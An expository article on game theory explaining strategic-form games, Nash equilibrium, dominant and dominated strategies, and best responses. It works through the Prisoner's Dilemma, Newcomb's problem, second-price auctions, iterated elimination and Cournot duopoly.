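# Nash Equilibrium, Best Responses and Dominant Strategies in Strategic-Form Games

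## Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the choices of two or more decision-makers jointly determine what happens to all of them. The decision-makers, or players, may be people, firms, governments, animals or computer programs. The simplest way to write down such a situation is the strategic form, also called the normal form, which lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies.

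Nash equilibrium, the best-known idea in the field, is a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Each player's strategy is a best response, meaning it gives that player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. Some games are easier to analyze because a player has a dominant strategy, which is a best response to anything the others might do. Understanding these concepts requires knowing what a strategy is and what a payoff measures.

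### Origins

*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) traces the idea behind Nash equilibrium back at least to 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot analysed firms that each choose how much to produce when the market price depends on everybody's output. A general theory took another century to develop. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a theorem about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player can gain only at the other's expense. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that established game theory as a field.

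Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was awkward outside the two-player zero-sum case. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, recounts how they tried to reduce every other game to a contest between two coalitions, which meant assuming that coalitions could form and hold together. John Nash, a doctoral student at Princeton, developed a theory that didn't use coalitions. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium for any finite game and proved that one exists, in about a page. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, set out the theory at length. Economists were slow to take an interest, and Giocoli reports that the 1950 paper received only sixty-three citations between 1966 and 1983. Nash shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1994.

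Nash called a game non-cooperative when each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", and forms no coalitions. The players need not be hostile, and they may end up helping each other. Theorists have since changed this definition slightly. In *Game Theory*, an open-access textbook, Bonanno (2015) defines non-cooperative games by the absence of binding agreements, so players may talk as long as they cannot sign an enforceable contract. His example is an industry in which antitrust law forbids firms to agree on prices.

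### The strategic form

A finite strategic-form game consists of:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to $n$;
- for each player $i$, a finite set $S_i$ of pure strategies;
- for each player $i$, a payoff function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every strategy profile.

A strategy profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is one strategy for each player, taken together. The detail to notice is that $u_i$ depends on the whole profile and not just on what player $i$ does. As Osborne points out, this is what separates a game from a collection of unrelated decision problems. In Cournot's model, for instance, firm $i$'s payoff is its profit,

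$$u_i(q_1, \dots, q_n) = q_i \, P(q_1 + \dots + q_n) - C_i(q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the firm's output, $C_i$ its cost function, and $P$ the market price for any given total output. Every rival's output sits inside the price term. (Cournot's firms can choose any quantity from zero upwards, so his game is not finite. Otherwise it fits the definition exactly.)

A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes the player's action in every situation where that player might have to act. When all players move once, without seeing what the others have done, the plan is a single action. In chess, a pure strategy would have to cover every position the player might face. In the strategic form, players commit to their plans once and for all, each before knowing anyone else's. Showing the order of moves requires a game tree.

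Most definitions in the subject vary one player's strategy while holding the others fixed. In the notation for this, $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone but player $i$, and $(s_i, s_{-i})$ is the full profile. Bonanno gives an example with three players. Player 1 chooses among $a$, $b$ and $c$, player 2 between $d$ and $e$, and player 3 between $f$ and $g$, which makes twelve profiles. If the profile is $s = (b, d, g)$, then $s_{-2} = (b, g)$. If player 2 switches from $d$ to $e$ while the others keep their strategies, the new profile is $(e, s_{-2})$, which is the same as $(b, e, g)$.

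### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The most famous game has two players with two strategies each. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the police have arrested two people who committed an armed robbery together. The police have too little evidence to convict them of the robbery, but enough to send each to prison for two years for stealing the getaway car. The chief inspector makes both prisoners the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five years. If neither confesses, each gets two years.

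Suppose that each prisoner cares only about his or her own sentence (nothing in the theory requires this). Write 4 for going free, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten years. The strategic form is then a small matrix:

| | Player II confesses | Player II refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player I confesses** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Player I refuses** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Player I picks the row and player II picks the column. The cell where the row and column meet lists player I's payoff first and player II's second, separated by a comma. If player I confesses and player II refuses, they reach the top right cell, where player I gets 4 and player II gets 0. In symbols, $u_1(\text{confess}, \text{refuse}) = 4$ and $u_2(\text{confess}, \text{refuse}) = 0$.

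Player I has no control over the column, so we compare player I's two options using the first numbers within each column. We compare player II's options using the second numbers within each row. The dilemma arises partly because confessing is the better option in every comparison.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who tried it out on two colleagues in early 1950. Albert Tucker, Nash's teacher at Princeton, later made up the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. The name seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The second of six examples in Nash's dissertation is a game with the same structure, but he gives it no special attention.

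### What the numbers mean

A payoff is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. It is not the prison sentence or sum of money the player receives. Bonanno calls a table of who gets which sentence a "game-frame", which becomes a game only when each player's ranking of the outcomes is added. The ranking must be complete (the player can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (a player who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C).

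For many purposes the order is all that matters. Payoffs of this kind are ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. Three of the works above in fact print three different sets of numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Lone confessor | Both refuse | Both confess | Lone refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Osborne | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
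| Nash | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 |

These are identical as ordinal games. In the top row, going free has twice the payoff of serving five years, but another row would give a different ratio for the same ranking, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more a prisoner likes going free.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices that involve chance. Suppose a prisoner had to choose between mutual confession for certain and a coin toss between the best outcome and the worst. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, the coin toss averages 2, the same as mutual confession, so the prisoner should be indifferent. With Osborne's payoffs the coin toss averages 1.5 against 1, and with Nash's it averages 0 against −1, so the prisoner should take the gamble. The three rows rank the outcomes identically but do not all lead to the same choice, so an average of ordinal payoffs is meaningless.

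The remedy of von Neumann and Morgenstern was to ask more of the players. They must be able to rank lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) as well as outcomes, and the ranking must obey certain axioms of consistency. A theorem then guarantees that there are utility numbers $U(o)$ for the outcomes such that the player prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a lottery that yields outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_m$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the expected utility is

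$$p_1 U(o_1) + p_2 U(o_2) + \dots + p_m U(o_m).$$

Payoffs are cardinal, which means that the gaps between them are meaningful. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Any other change to the payoffs represents different preferences about risk.

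If the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 are cardinal, they describe how a prisoner ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. Dividing by 4 rescales them to 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. A prisoner with these payoffs is indifferent between two years for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of freedom and a 25% chance of ten years. The prisoner is also indifferent between five years for certain and a coin toss between freedom and ten years. Bonanno shows that one can construct a person's whole utility function by asking which gambles they find exactly as good as certain outcomes.

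The 75% gamble averages two and a half years in prison, so a prisoner who likes it as much as two years for certain has a slight taste for risk. This taste is not irrational, because Bonanno treats a person's attitude to risk as part of their preferences, which are neither rational nor irrational.

### Mixed strategies

Players can randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their pure strategies, for example "confess with probability ½, refuse with probability ½". A pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single plan.

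The payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is an expected value. The players randomise independently, so the probability of reaching any particular cell of the matrix is the product of the probabilities of the strategies that lead to it. Multiply each cell's payoff by its probability and add up. The general formula, as it appears in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a survey of computational complexity, comes to

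$$u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{s} u_i(s) \cdot \sigma_1(s_1) \, \sigma_2(s_2) \cdots \sigma_n(s_n),$$

where $\sigma_j(s_j)$ is the probability with which player $j$ plays $s_j$, and the sum runs over all profiles of pure strategies.

Suppose player I confesses with probability ½ and player II with probability ¼. Player I's expected payoff works out as follows:

| Player I, player II | Probability | Payoff to player I | Product |
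|---|---|---|---|
| confess, confess | ½ × ¼ = ⅛ | 2 | 0.25 |
| confess, refuse | ½ × ¾ = ⅜ | 4 | 1.5 |
| refuse, confess | ½ × ¼ = ⅛ | 0 | 0 |
| refuse, refuse | ½ × ¾ = ⅜ | 3 | 1.125 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **2.875** |

The same sum with player II's payoffs gives 1.875.

Player I's expected payoff can be calculated more quickly from the pure strategies. Against player II's mixture, confessing for certain would give player I an expected 3.5 and refusing for certain would give 2.25. Player I does each half the time, so the expected payoff is the average of the two, again 2.875. In every game, with the others' strategies fixed, a mixed strategy's payoff is the average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, weighted by their probabilities. A mixed strategy can therefore never do better than the best pure strategy it contains.

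### Pareto efficiency

Each payoff measures an outcome for one player. To judge an outcome for all the players together, economists usually start with Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, mutual confession is not Pareto efficient, because both players do better at 3, 3 than at 2, 2. The other three outcomes are all Pareto efficient, even the two with unequal payoffs, since Pareto efficiency does not require fairness. At 4, 0, for example, player I already has the highest payoff in the matrix, and any change that helped player II would lower player I's payoff.

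The standard also doesn't compare one player's payoff with another's, so the same three cells still meet it if we multiply all of player II's payoffs by 100. The ranking of cells by total payoff, however, can change. In the original matrix, mutual refusal has a higher total (6) than the cell where only player II confesses (4). After the multiplication, the totals are 303 and 400, although player II's preferences haven't changed. Adding payoffs across players therefore requires assuming that their scales are comparable.

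Mixed strategies make new combinations of expected payoffs available, which can change whether an outcome is Pareto efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition for a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma: mutual refusal stays Pareto efficient as long as its payoff is at least the average of the lone confessor's and the lone refuser's. Here that average is 2 and mutual refusal pays 3, so the condition holds. If the lone confessor's payoff rises from 4 to 10, the ranking of outcomes stays the same but the condition fails. If each player then tosses a coin to decide whether to confess, each expects (10 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 3.75, which is more than the 3 each gets when both refuse for certain.

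## Dominant and dominated strategies

Player I does better by confessing whichever column of the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix player II chooses, so player I doesn't need to guess that choice. Game theorists say that confessing dominates refusing.

### Strict and weak dominance

Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be two strategies of player $i$. Strategy $s_i$ strictly dominates $t_i$ if

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } s_{-i}.$$

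It weakly dominates $t_i$ if

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } s_{-i},$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one $s_{-i}$. Weak dominance allows ties, as long as there isn't a tie in every case. It is enough to check the others' pure strategies, because a payoff against a mixed strategy is just a weighted average of payoffs against pure ones.

Both definitions compare two strategies. A strategy is *dominant* if it dominates every alternative the player has, and *dominated* if at least one alternative dominates it. When a player has only two strategies, a dominant one always comes with a dominated one. With three or more, a player can easily have a dominated strategy and no dominant one. Here are player I's payoffs in a game of this kind:

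| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

Top and Middle both strictly dominate Bottom, so player I can rule Bottom out. To choose between Top and Middle, player I must still guess which column the other player will choose.

A player can have at most one dominant strategy, even if it is only weakly dominant. If there were two, each would have to give a higher payoff than the other against some combination of the other players' strategies and never a lower one, which is impossible.

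### The argument for confessing

Written out in full, the argument that player I should confess runs as follows:

1. Player II will either confess or refuse.
2. If player II confesses, player I gets 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing.
3. If player II refuses, player I gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing.
4. Player II's choice does not depend on player I's.
5. If one option is better than another in every case, and the choice between them makes no difference to which case arises, then it is rational to take the better option.
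6. Therefore it is rational for player I to confess.

The same argument applies to player II, so both confess and end up at 2, 2 rather than 3, 3.

The payoffs already include any guilt a prisoner feels about betraying a partner, so guilt is not an objection to this argument. If guilt changed how the prisoners ranked the outcomes, they would be playing a different game.

The dominance argument fails without the premise that player II's choice doesn't depend on player I's. For example, a student who hates studying might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in either case she would rather not have studied. Both comparisons may be correct, but she ignores the effect of studying on whether she passes.

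Some people think the prisoners' argument contains a similar mistake. The prisoners are in identical situations and are equally rational, so presumably they will make the same choice. In that case the only possible outcomes are 3, 3 and 2, 2, so each prisoner should refuse.

### Is the dilemma a Newcomb problem?

The philosopher David Lewis connected this reply to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick had published in 1969. You see a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing. You will get whatever is in the opaque box, and you may also take the thousand. Someone very good at predicting people's choices put the million in the box if and only if they predicted that you would leave the thousand. The contents are now fixed, so taking the thousand makes you a thousand dollars richer either way. But people who leave the thousand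 usually get the million, while those who take it usually get only the thousand.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are really one. He offered each prisoner a thousand dollars, to take or leave. A prisoner who leaves it gets no reward for doing so, but the partner receives a million:

| | Player II takes | Player II leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player I takes** | $1,000, $1,000 | $1,001,000, $0 |
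| **Player I leaves** | $0, $1,001,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |

Taking the thousand corresponds to confessing in the original prisoner's dilemma, and the outcomes have the same ranking. Player I gets the million if and only if player II leaves the thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem player I would get it if and only if someone predicted that player I would leave the thousand.

Lewis closed this gap in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result would be good evidence of what player I will do. One such process is to put a replica of player I in the same situation and watch what the replica does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

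Another person may be a poor replica, but Lewis showed that a very poor one will do. Let $a$ be the probability that player II takes the thousand given that player I does, and $b$ the probability that player II leaves it given that player I does. Player I's expected winnings are then

$$\text{take: } 1{,}000 + (1-a) \times 1{,}000{,}000, \qquad \text{leave: } b \times 1{,}000{,}000.$$

If player I values money in proportion to the amount, leaving the thousand has the higher expected payoff when the average of $a$ and $b$ is more than 0.5005. The partner's choice therefore only has to be slightly better evidence than a coin toss.

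The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, though. Suppose the cardinal payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and player II matches player I's choice with probability $p$, whichever choice that is. Confessing has an expected payoff of $2p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 2p$, and refusing has $3p$, so refusing is better only if $p$ is above 0.8. Two strangers could plausibly pass Lewis's threshold and still be well below this one.

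These calculations follow *evidential decision theory*, which judges an option by how things will probably turn out given that one chooses it. An evidential decision theorist would advise sufficiently similar prisoners to refuse, because if one refuses, the other has probably refused too.

*Causal decision theory* judges an option by what it causes. Player I's choice has no effect on player II, so the probability that player II refuses, call it $q$, must be the same whichever option we are evaluating. Confessing then has an expected payoff of $2(1-q) + 4q = 2 + 2q$, against $3q$ for refusing. The difference is $2 - q$, which is always at least 1, so confessing is better. Lewis agreed, and thought it rational to confess even if the prisoners are certain to decide alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other betrays him. A prisoner who refuses gains evidence that his partner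 will refuse too, but he receives a lower payoff than he would have received by confessing.

Causal and evidential decision theorists interpret the independence premise differently. Causal decision theorists think the dominance argument requires only that player I's choice doesn't *influence* player II's, which is true of any two prisoners in separate cells. Evidential decision theorists think it requires that player I's choice is no *evidence* about player II's, which can easily be false.

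The evidential side looks strongest when the players are exact duplicates. Leslie (1991) imagined having a double in another half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does, so that he could kill a bird there by throwing a stone here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and argued that it is as good as real causation for ensuring that something happens. If two prisoners were such doubles, one could never confess while the other refused, so the lone confessor's payoff of 4 seems irrelevant to both. But if the prisoners are merely similar, player I can't ensure anything about player II by refusing, so Leslie's argument gives much less support to refusing.

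Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, held that only some dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and only some Newcomb problems are dilemmas. Lewis had already granted that if a prisoner thinks the partner's choice is no guide to his own, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend confessing. He was still willing to call this case a version of Newcomb's problem, but that seems mostly a matter of labels. Standard game theory avoids the dispute by assuming that the players' choices are both causally and evidentially independent. The formula for expected payoffs multiplies the players' probabilities, which would be wrong if one player's choice were evidence about another's.

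### Dominance by a mixed strategy

A mixed strategy can dominate a pure strategy even when no pure strategy does. Suppose player I's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 1 |

Neither Top nor Middle dominates Bottom, because Top has a lower payoff than Bottom against Right, and Middle has a lower payoff against Left. But if player I tosses a fair coin to choose between Top and Middle, the expected payoff is 1.5 in both columns, which is higher than Bottom's 1. More generally, if player I plays Top with probability $p$ and Middle otherwise, the expected payoff is $3p$ against Left and $3(1-p)$ against Right, so the mixture strictly dominates Bottom whenever $p$ is between ⅓ and ⅔.

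Bottom is never player I's best choice, whatever player I believes about player II. If player I thinks Left is at least as likely as Right, Top has an expected payoff of at least 1.5. Otherwise, Middle has an expected payoff of more than 1.5. Bottom guarantees only 1, so player I can do better in expectation without tossing a coin. Tossing the coin could leave player I with 0, but cardinal payoffs already take the player's attitude to risk into account.

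The argument depends on the payoffs being cardinal. If we replace both 3s with 1.5, player I ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the even mixture now has an expected payoff of only 0.75, and neither it nor any other mixture dominates Bottom. Dominance by a pure strategy, in contrast, depends only on the order of the payoffs.

### The second-price auction

Weakly dominant strategies are useful in designing auctions. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961) showed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that bidders in such an auction can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them.

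To prove it, let $v$ be the item's value to a bidder and $m$ the highest bid from anyone else. The bidder gets $v - m$ by winning and 0 by losing.

- If $m < v$, bidding $v$ wins the item at a profit of $v - m$. Any other winning bid earns the same profit, since the price is still $m$, and any losing bid earns 0.
- If $m > v$, bidding $v$ loses and earns 0. Any other losing bid also earns 0, and any winning bid makes a loss, because the price is above $v$.
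- If $m = v$, every bid earns 0, whether or not it wins.

So bidding $v$ is never worse than any alternative. To be weakly dominant, it must also be better than each alternative in at least one case. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the bidder. A bid of $80 would miss a $10 profit if the highest rival bid were $90, and a bid of $120 would lose $10 if the highest rival bid were $110. The same reasoning works for every bid other than $v$, since the highest rival bid could always fall between that bid and $v$. Dominance is only weak because different bids give the same payoff in many cases. If the highest rival bid is $50, bids of $80, $100 and $120 all win the item for $50.

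In the more familiar first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, bidding $v$ guarantees a profit of zero. Bidders must bid less than $v$ to make a profit, and how much less depends on how they expect their rivals to bid. Vickrey worked out a simple case in which $N$ bidders care only about their expected profit and draw their values from the same uniform distribution starting at zero. In equilibrium, each bids a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of their value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. In a second-price auction, bidders don't need to work this out because they only need to know what the item is worth to them.

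Charging the winner the third-highest bid would not work as well. Vickrey pointed out that bidders would then want to bid above their values, because they could profit whenever the second-highest bid was above their value and the third-highest was below it. The best bid would again depend on what the others bid.

The proof also assumes that a bidder can't change $m$ by bidding differently. Collusion can break this assumption, since one bidder may pay another to bid low. A dishonest seller can also break it by looking at the bids and then adding a fake one just below the highest. The winner would then pay almost their full bid, and bidding $v$ would no longer be a dominant strategy. Vickrey proposed that bidders deliver their bids to a trustworthy third party, who would pass them all to the seller at once.

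### Iterated elimination

Most games have no dominant strategies, but it can still be possible to solve them by crossing out dominated ones. Imagine two ice-cream sellers who each choose one of five spots along a beach, numbered 1 to 5. Ten customers sit at each spot. Customers walk to the nearest seller, and if both are equally near, half go to each. The table gives the number of customers a seller gets from each spot, depending on where the rival stands:

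| Own spot | Rival at 1 | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 | Rival at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 25 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **2** | 40 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| **3** | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| **4** | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| **5** | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Spot 3 strictly dominates spots 1 and 5. It doesn't dominate spot 2, because if the rival is at spot 1, a seller gets 40 customers at spot 2 but only 35 at spot 3. Spots 1 and 5 are also strictly dominated for the rival, so a seller who thinks the rival is rational can ignore those two columns. In each of the three remaining columns, spot 3 attracts more customers than spot 2 or 4. Both sellers therefore choose spot 3, the middle of the beach.

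This procedure is called iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Each round requires the players to know more about each other. A seller only has to be rational to rule out the ends of the beach, but must also believe that the rival is rational to rule out spots 2 and 4. A game with more rounds would require beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and so on, which is the chain of reasoning behind rationalizable strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all theorists agree that rational players avoid strictly dominated strategies. This agreement about the first round doesn't settle how many further rounds we can expect real people to follow.

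We could have crossed out spot 1 for one seller, then spot 5 for the other, and continued in any order. In a finite game, the order never affects which strategies remain. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (Apt, 2010) gives a short proof and credits the original result for dominance by pure strategies to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990).

The main step is to show that a strictly dominated strategy $t$ stays strictly dominated if we cross out other strictly dominated strategies first. We may have crossed out the strategy that dominated $t$, but only because another strategy dominated it, and that strategy must dominate $t$ too. If we follow this chain upwards, we eventually reach a strategy that nothing dominates, because there are finitely many strategies and the chain can't form a cycle. We can't have crossed that strategy out. It did better than $t$ against everything the other players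 could do, so it still does better against whatever strategies they have left.

If we cross out only some of the dominated strategies, we can therefore still reach the game we would get by crossing out all of them at once. So if we start with different eliminations, we can always continue to the same game. Since a finite game must eventually run out of strategies to cross out, Newman's lemma implies that every order leaves the same strategies. The proof also works for dominance by mixed strategies, with one extra step. If a dominating mixture includes a strategy that we have crossed out, we replace that strategy with the mixture that dominated it.

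In infinite games, the result of eliminating strictly dominated strategies can depend on which ones are eliminated first. Suppose a single player names any whole number and receives that number as a payoff. Every number is strictly dominated by the next one up. We could eliminate every number except 7, or every number except 12, and have nothing left to eliminate. *When Order matters for Iterated Strict Dominance* proves that this can't happen if the strategy sets are compact and the payoff functions are continuous. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

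### Eliminating weakly dominated strategies

With weak dominance, the order can matter even in very small games:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (top) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** (middle) | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** (bottom) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we cross out T first, R weakly dominates L for player II, because the two are tied against M and R is better against B. We then cross out L, and the payoffs are 2, 1 whichever row player I picks. But if we cross out B first, L weakly dominates R, because the two are tied against M and L is better against T. We then cross out R, and the payoffs are 1, 1. If we cross out T and B together, player II is indifferent between L and R, and both pairs of payoffs remain possible.

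The proof for strict dominance fails here because weak dominance can depend on a single cell. After T is deleted, R weakly dominates L only because R gives a strictly higher payoff in row B. If we then delete B, L is no longer dominated.

There is a further problem, which doesn't depend on the order:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B, because player I does better with T if player II plays R. We cross out B, after which L strictly dominates R, so we cross out R too. Player I can now be sure that player II will play L, and against L, B does as well as T. We crossed out B because player II might play R, and then crossed out R because player I would not play B. *The reasoning-based EU procedure* calls this the undercutting problem. Hillas and Samet (2014) argue that, because of it, iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies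 fails to describe players who all know that they all avoid weakly dominated strategies. They propose a different procedure, in which the order of elimination doesn't matter.

As a compromise, some theorists prefer to delete the weakly dominated strategies once, at the start, and only strictly dominated ones after that, because players know their own payoffs but may be slightly unsure of other players' payoffs. In the game with rows T, M and B, this leaves player I with M and player II with both columns. The result is less definite, but it isn't arbitrary.

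Even crossing out one weakly dominated strategy can be questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the economist David Kreps, which these payoffs fit:

| | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$s_1$** | 10, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **$s_2$** | 10, 11 | 2, 0 |

For player I, $s_1$ weakly dominates $s_2$. If we cross out $s_2$, player II will choose $t_2$, and the players get 5 and 2. But $(s_2, t_1)$, which gives them 10 and 11, is also an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Crossing out $s_2$ therefore removes an equilibrium that is much better for both players.

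The argument for crossing out $s_2$ is that $s_1$ gives player I some protection if player II plays $t_2$. If player II plays $t_2$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected payoff is $10 - 5\varepsilon$ from $s_1$ and $10 - 8\varepsilon$ from $s_2$, so $s_1$ is better for any $\varepsilon > 0$. But the advantage is only $3\varepsilon$, and if player II expects player I to be this cautious, player II will switch to $t_2$ and player I's payoff will fall from 10 to 5.

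If the players can talk beforehand, they could agree on $(s_2, t_1)$. Player I would gain nothing by breaking the agreement, but would also lose nothing as long as player II kept to it. Player II would therefore be relying on player I's goodwill, though $t_1$ can be the better choice even if player I will probably break the agreement. If player I plays $s_2$ with probability $q$, then $t_1$ gives player II an expected $11q$ and $t_2$ gives $2(1-q)$, so $t_1$ is better whenever $q$ is more than 2/13, or about 15%.

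## Best responses

In Kreps's example, player II's better choice depends on how likely player I is to play $s_2$. In most games, a player likewise can't choose well without some idea of what the others will do. A best response can therefore be defined relative to a belief about the others' strategies as well as to the strategies themselves.

### The best-response correspondence

A belief of player $i$ is a probability distribution $\mu$ over the others' strategies $s_{-i}$. Write $u_i(s_i, \mu)$ for the expected payoff of $s_i$ under that belief. Player $i$'s best responses to $\mu$ form the set

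$$BR_i(\mu) = \{\, s_i \in S_i : u_i(s_i, \mu) \ge u_i(t_i, \mu) \text{ for every } t_i \in S_i \,\}.$$

If player $i$ is certain of the others' strategies $s_{-i}$, we can write the set of player $i$'s best responses as $BR_i(s_{-i})$. A Nash equilibrium is then a profile $s$ in which each player $i$'s strategy $s_i$ belongs to $BR_i(s_{-i})$.

$BR_i$ is a correspondence rather than a function because its value is a set, which can contain several strategies if there are ties. In Kreps's example, both of player II's strategies are best responses when player I plays $s_2$ with probability exactly 2/13. In a second-price auction where the highest rival bid is $50, a bidder who values the item at $100 has infinitely many best responses, since every bid above $50 wins the item for $50. A player in a finite game has at least one best response to any belief, because a finite list of payoffs has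 a highest number.

A strategy is a best response relative to a belief about what the other players will do, and a dominant strategy is a best response to every such belief. If the strategy is strictly dominant, it is the only best response to each belief. If it is weakly dominant, other strategies may tie with it. A strictly dominated strategy, such as refusing to confess in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is never a best response.

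### When a mixed strategy is a best response

Consider again player I's payoffs in this game from the previous section:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

If player I thinks Left has probability $p$, the expected payoffs are $1 + 3p$ from Top, $3 - p$ from Middle and $p$ from Bottom. Top is the only best response if $p$ is above ½, and Middle is if $p$ is below ½. At exactly ½, Top, Middle and every mixture of the two have an expected payoff of 2.5.

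A mixed strategy is a best response to a belief if and only if every pure strategy it uses is also a best response to that belief. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, proves this by moving probability from worse strategies to better ones. Suppose $p$ is ½ and player I mixes Top and Bottom equally. Top has an expected payoff of 2.5 and Bottom 0.5, so the mixture's expected payoff is 1.5. Moving Bottom's share of the probability to Top adds ½ × (2.5 − 0.5) = 1. Any mixture that includes an inferior strategy can be improved in the same way. Conversely, if every strategy in a mixture has the highest available expected payoff, the mixture has that payoff too.

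If a mixed strategy is a best response to a belief, the player must be indifferent between all the pure strategies it plays with positive probability. A player therefore never needs to randomise to respond optimally.

### Cournot's duopoly

Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two proprietors selling identical spring water, each deciding independently how much to supply. Suppose the price is 120 minus their total output and each unit costs 30 to produce. Firm 1's profit is then

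$$q_1(120 - q_1 - q_2) - 30q_1 = q_1(90 - q_1 - q_2).$$

For a fixed $q_2$ below 90, the graph of this profit is a parabola that crosses zero at $q_1 = 0$ and $q_1 = 90 - q_2$. The peak is halfway between, so

$$BR_1(q_2) = \frac{90 - q_2}{2}.$$

If the rival produces 90 or more, the best response is to produce nothing. The same formula with the firms swapped gives firm 2's best response.

Suppose firm 1 starts with the output it would choose if it had no rival, and the firms then take turns responding to each other:

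| Step | Firm that responds | Output | Difference from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 | 45 | +15 |
| 2 | Firm 2 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | Firm 1 | 33.75 | +3.75 |
| 4 | Firm 2 | 28.125 | −1.875 |

If the rival's output is $30 + d$, a firm's best response is $30 - d/2$. Each response therefore halves the difference from 30 and reverses its sign, so both outputs approach 30. Cournot described these reactions as "constantly declining in amplitude". Once both firms produce 30, neither can gain by changing its output alone.

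At that point the price is 60 and each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900. A monopolist who owned both springs would produce 45 in total and sell at 75, for a profit of 2,025, or 1,012.5 per spring. Cournot asked why the two proprietors don't settle on this more profitable arrangement. If we allow each firm only two outputs, half the monopoly output or 30, the profits are:

| | Firm 2 produces 22.5 | Firm 2 produces 30 |
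|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 produces 22.5** | 1,012.5, 1,012.5 | 843.75, 1,125 |
| **Firm 1 produces 30** | 1,125, 843.75 | 900, 900 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which producing 30 is strictly dominant. Producing 30 is not dominant in the full game, because the best response to a rival's output of 22.5 is 33.75, which earns about 1,139. But a firm still has a reason to depart from the joint monopoly output, and Cournot concluded that the arrangement "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement". Buyers are better off without such an agreement, since they pay 60 rather than 75.

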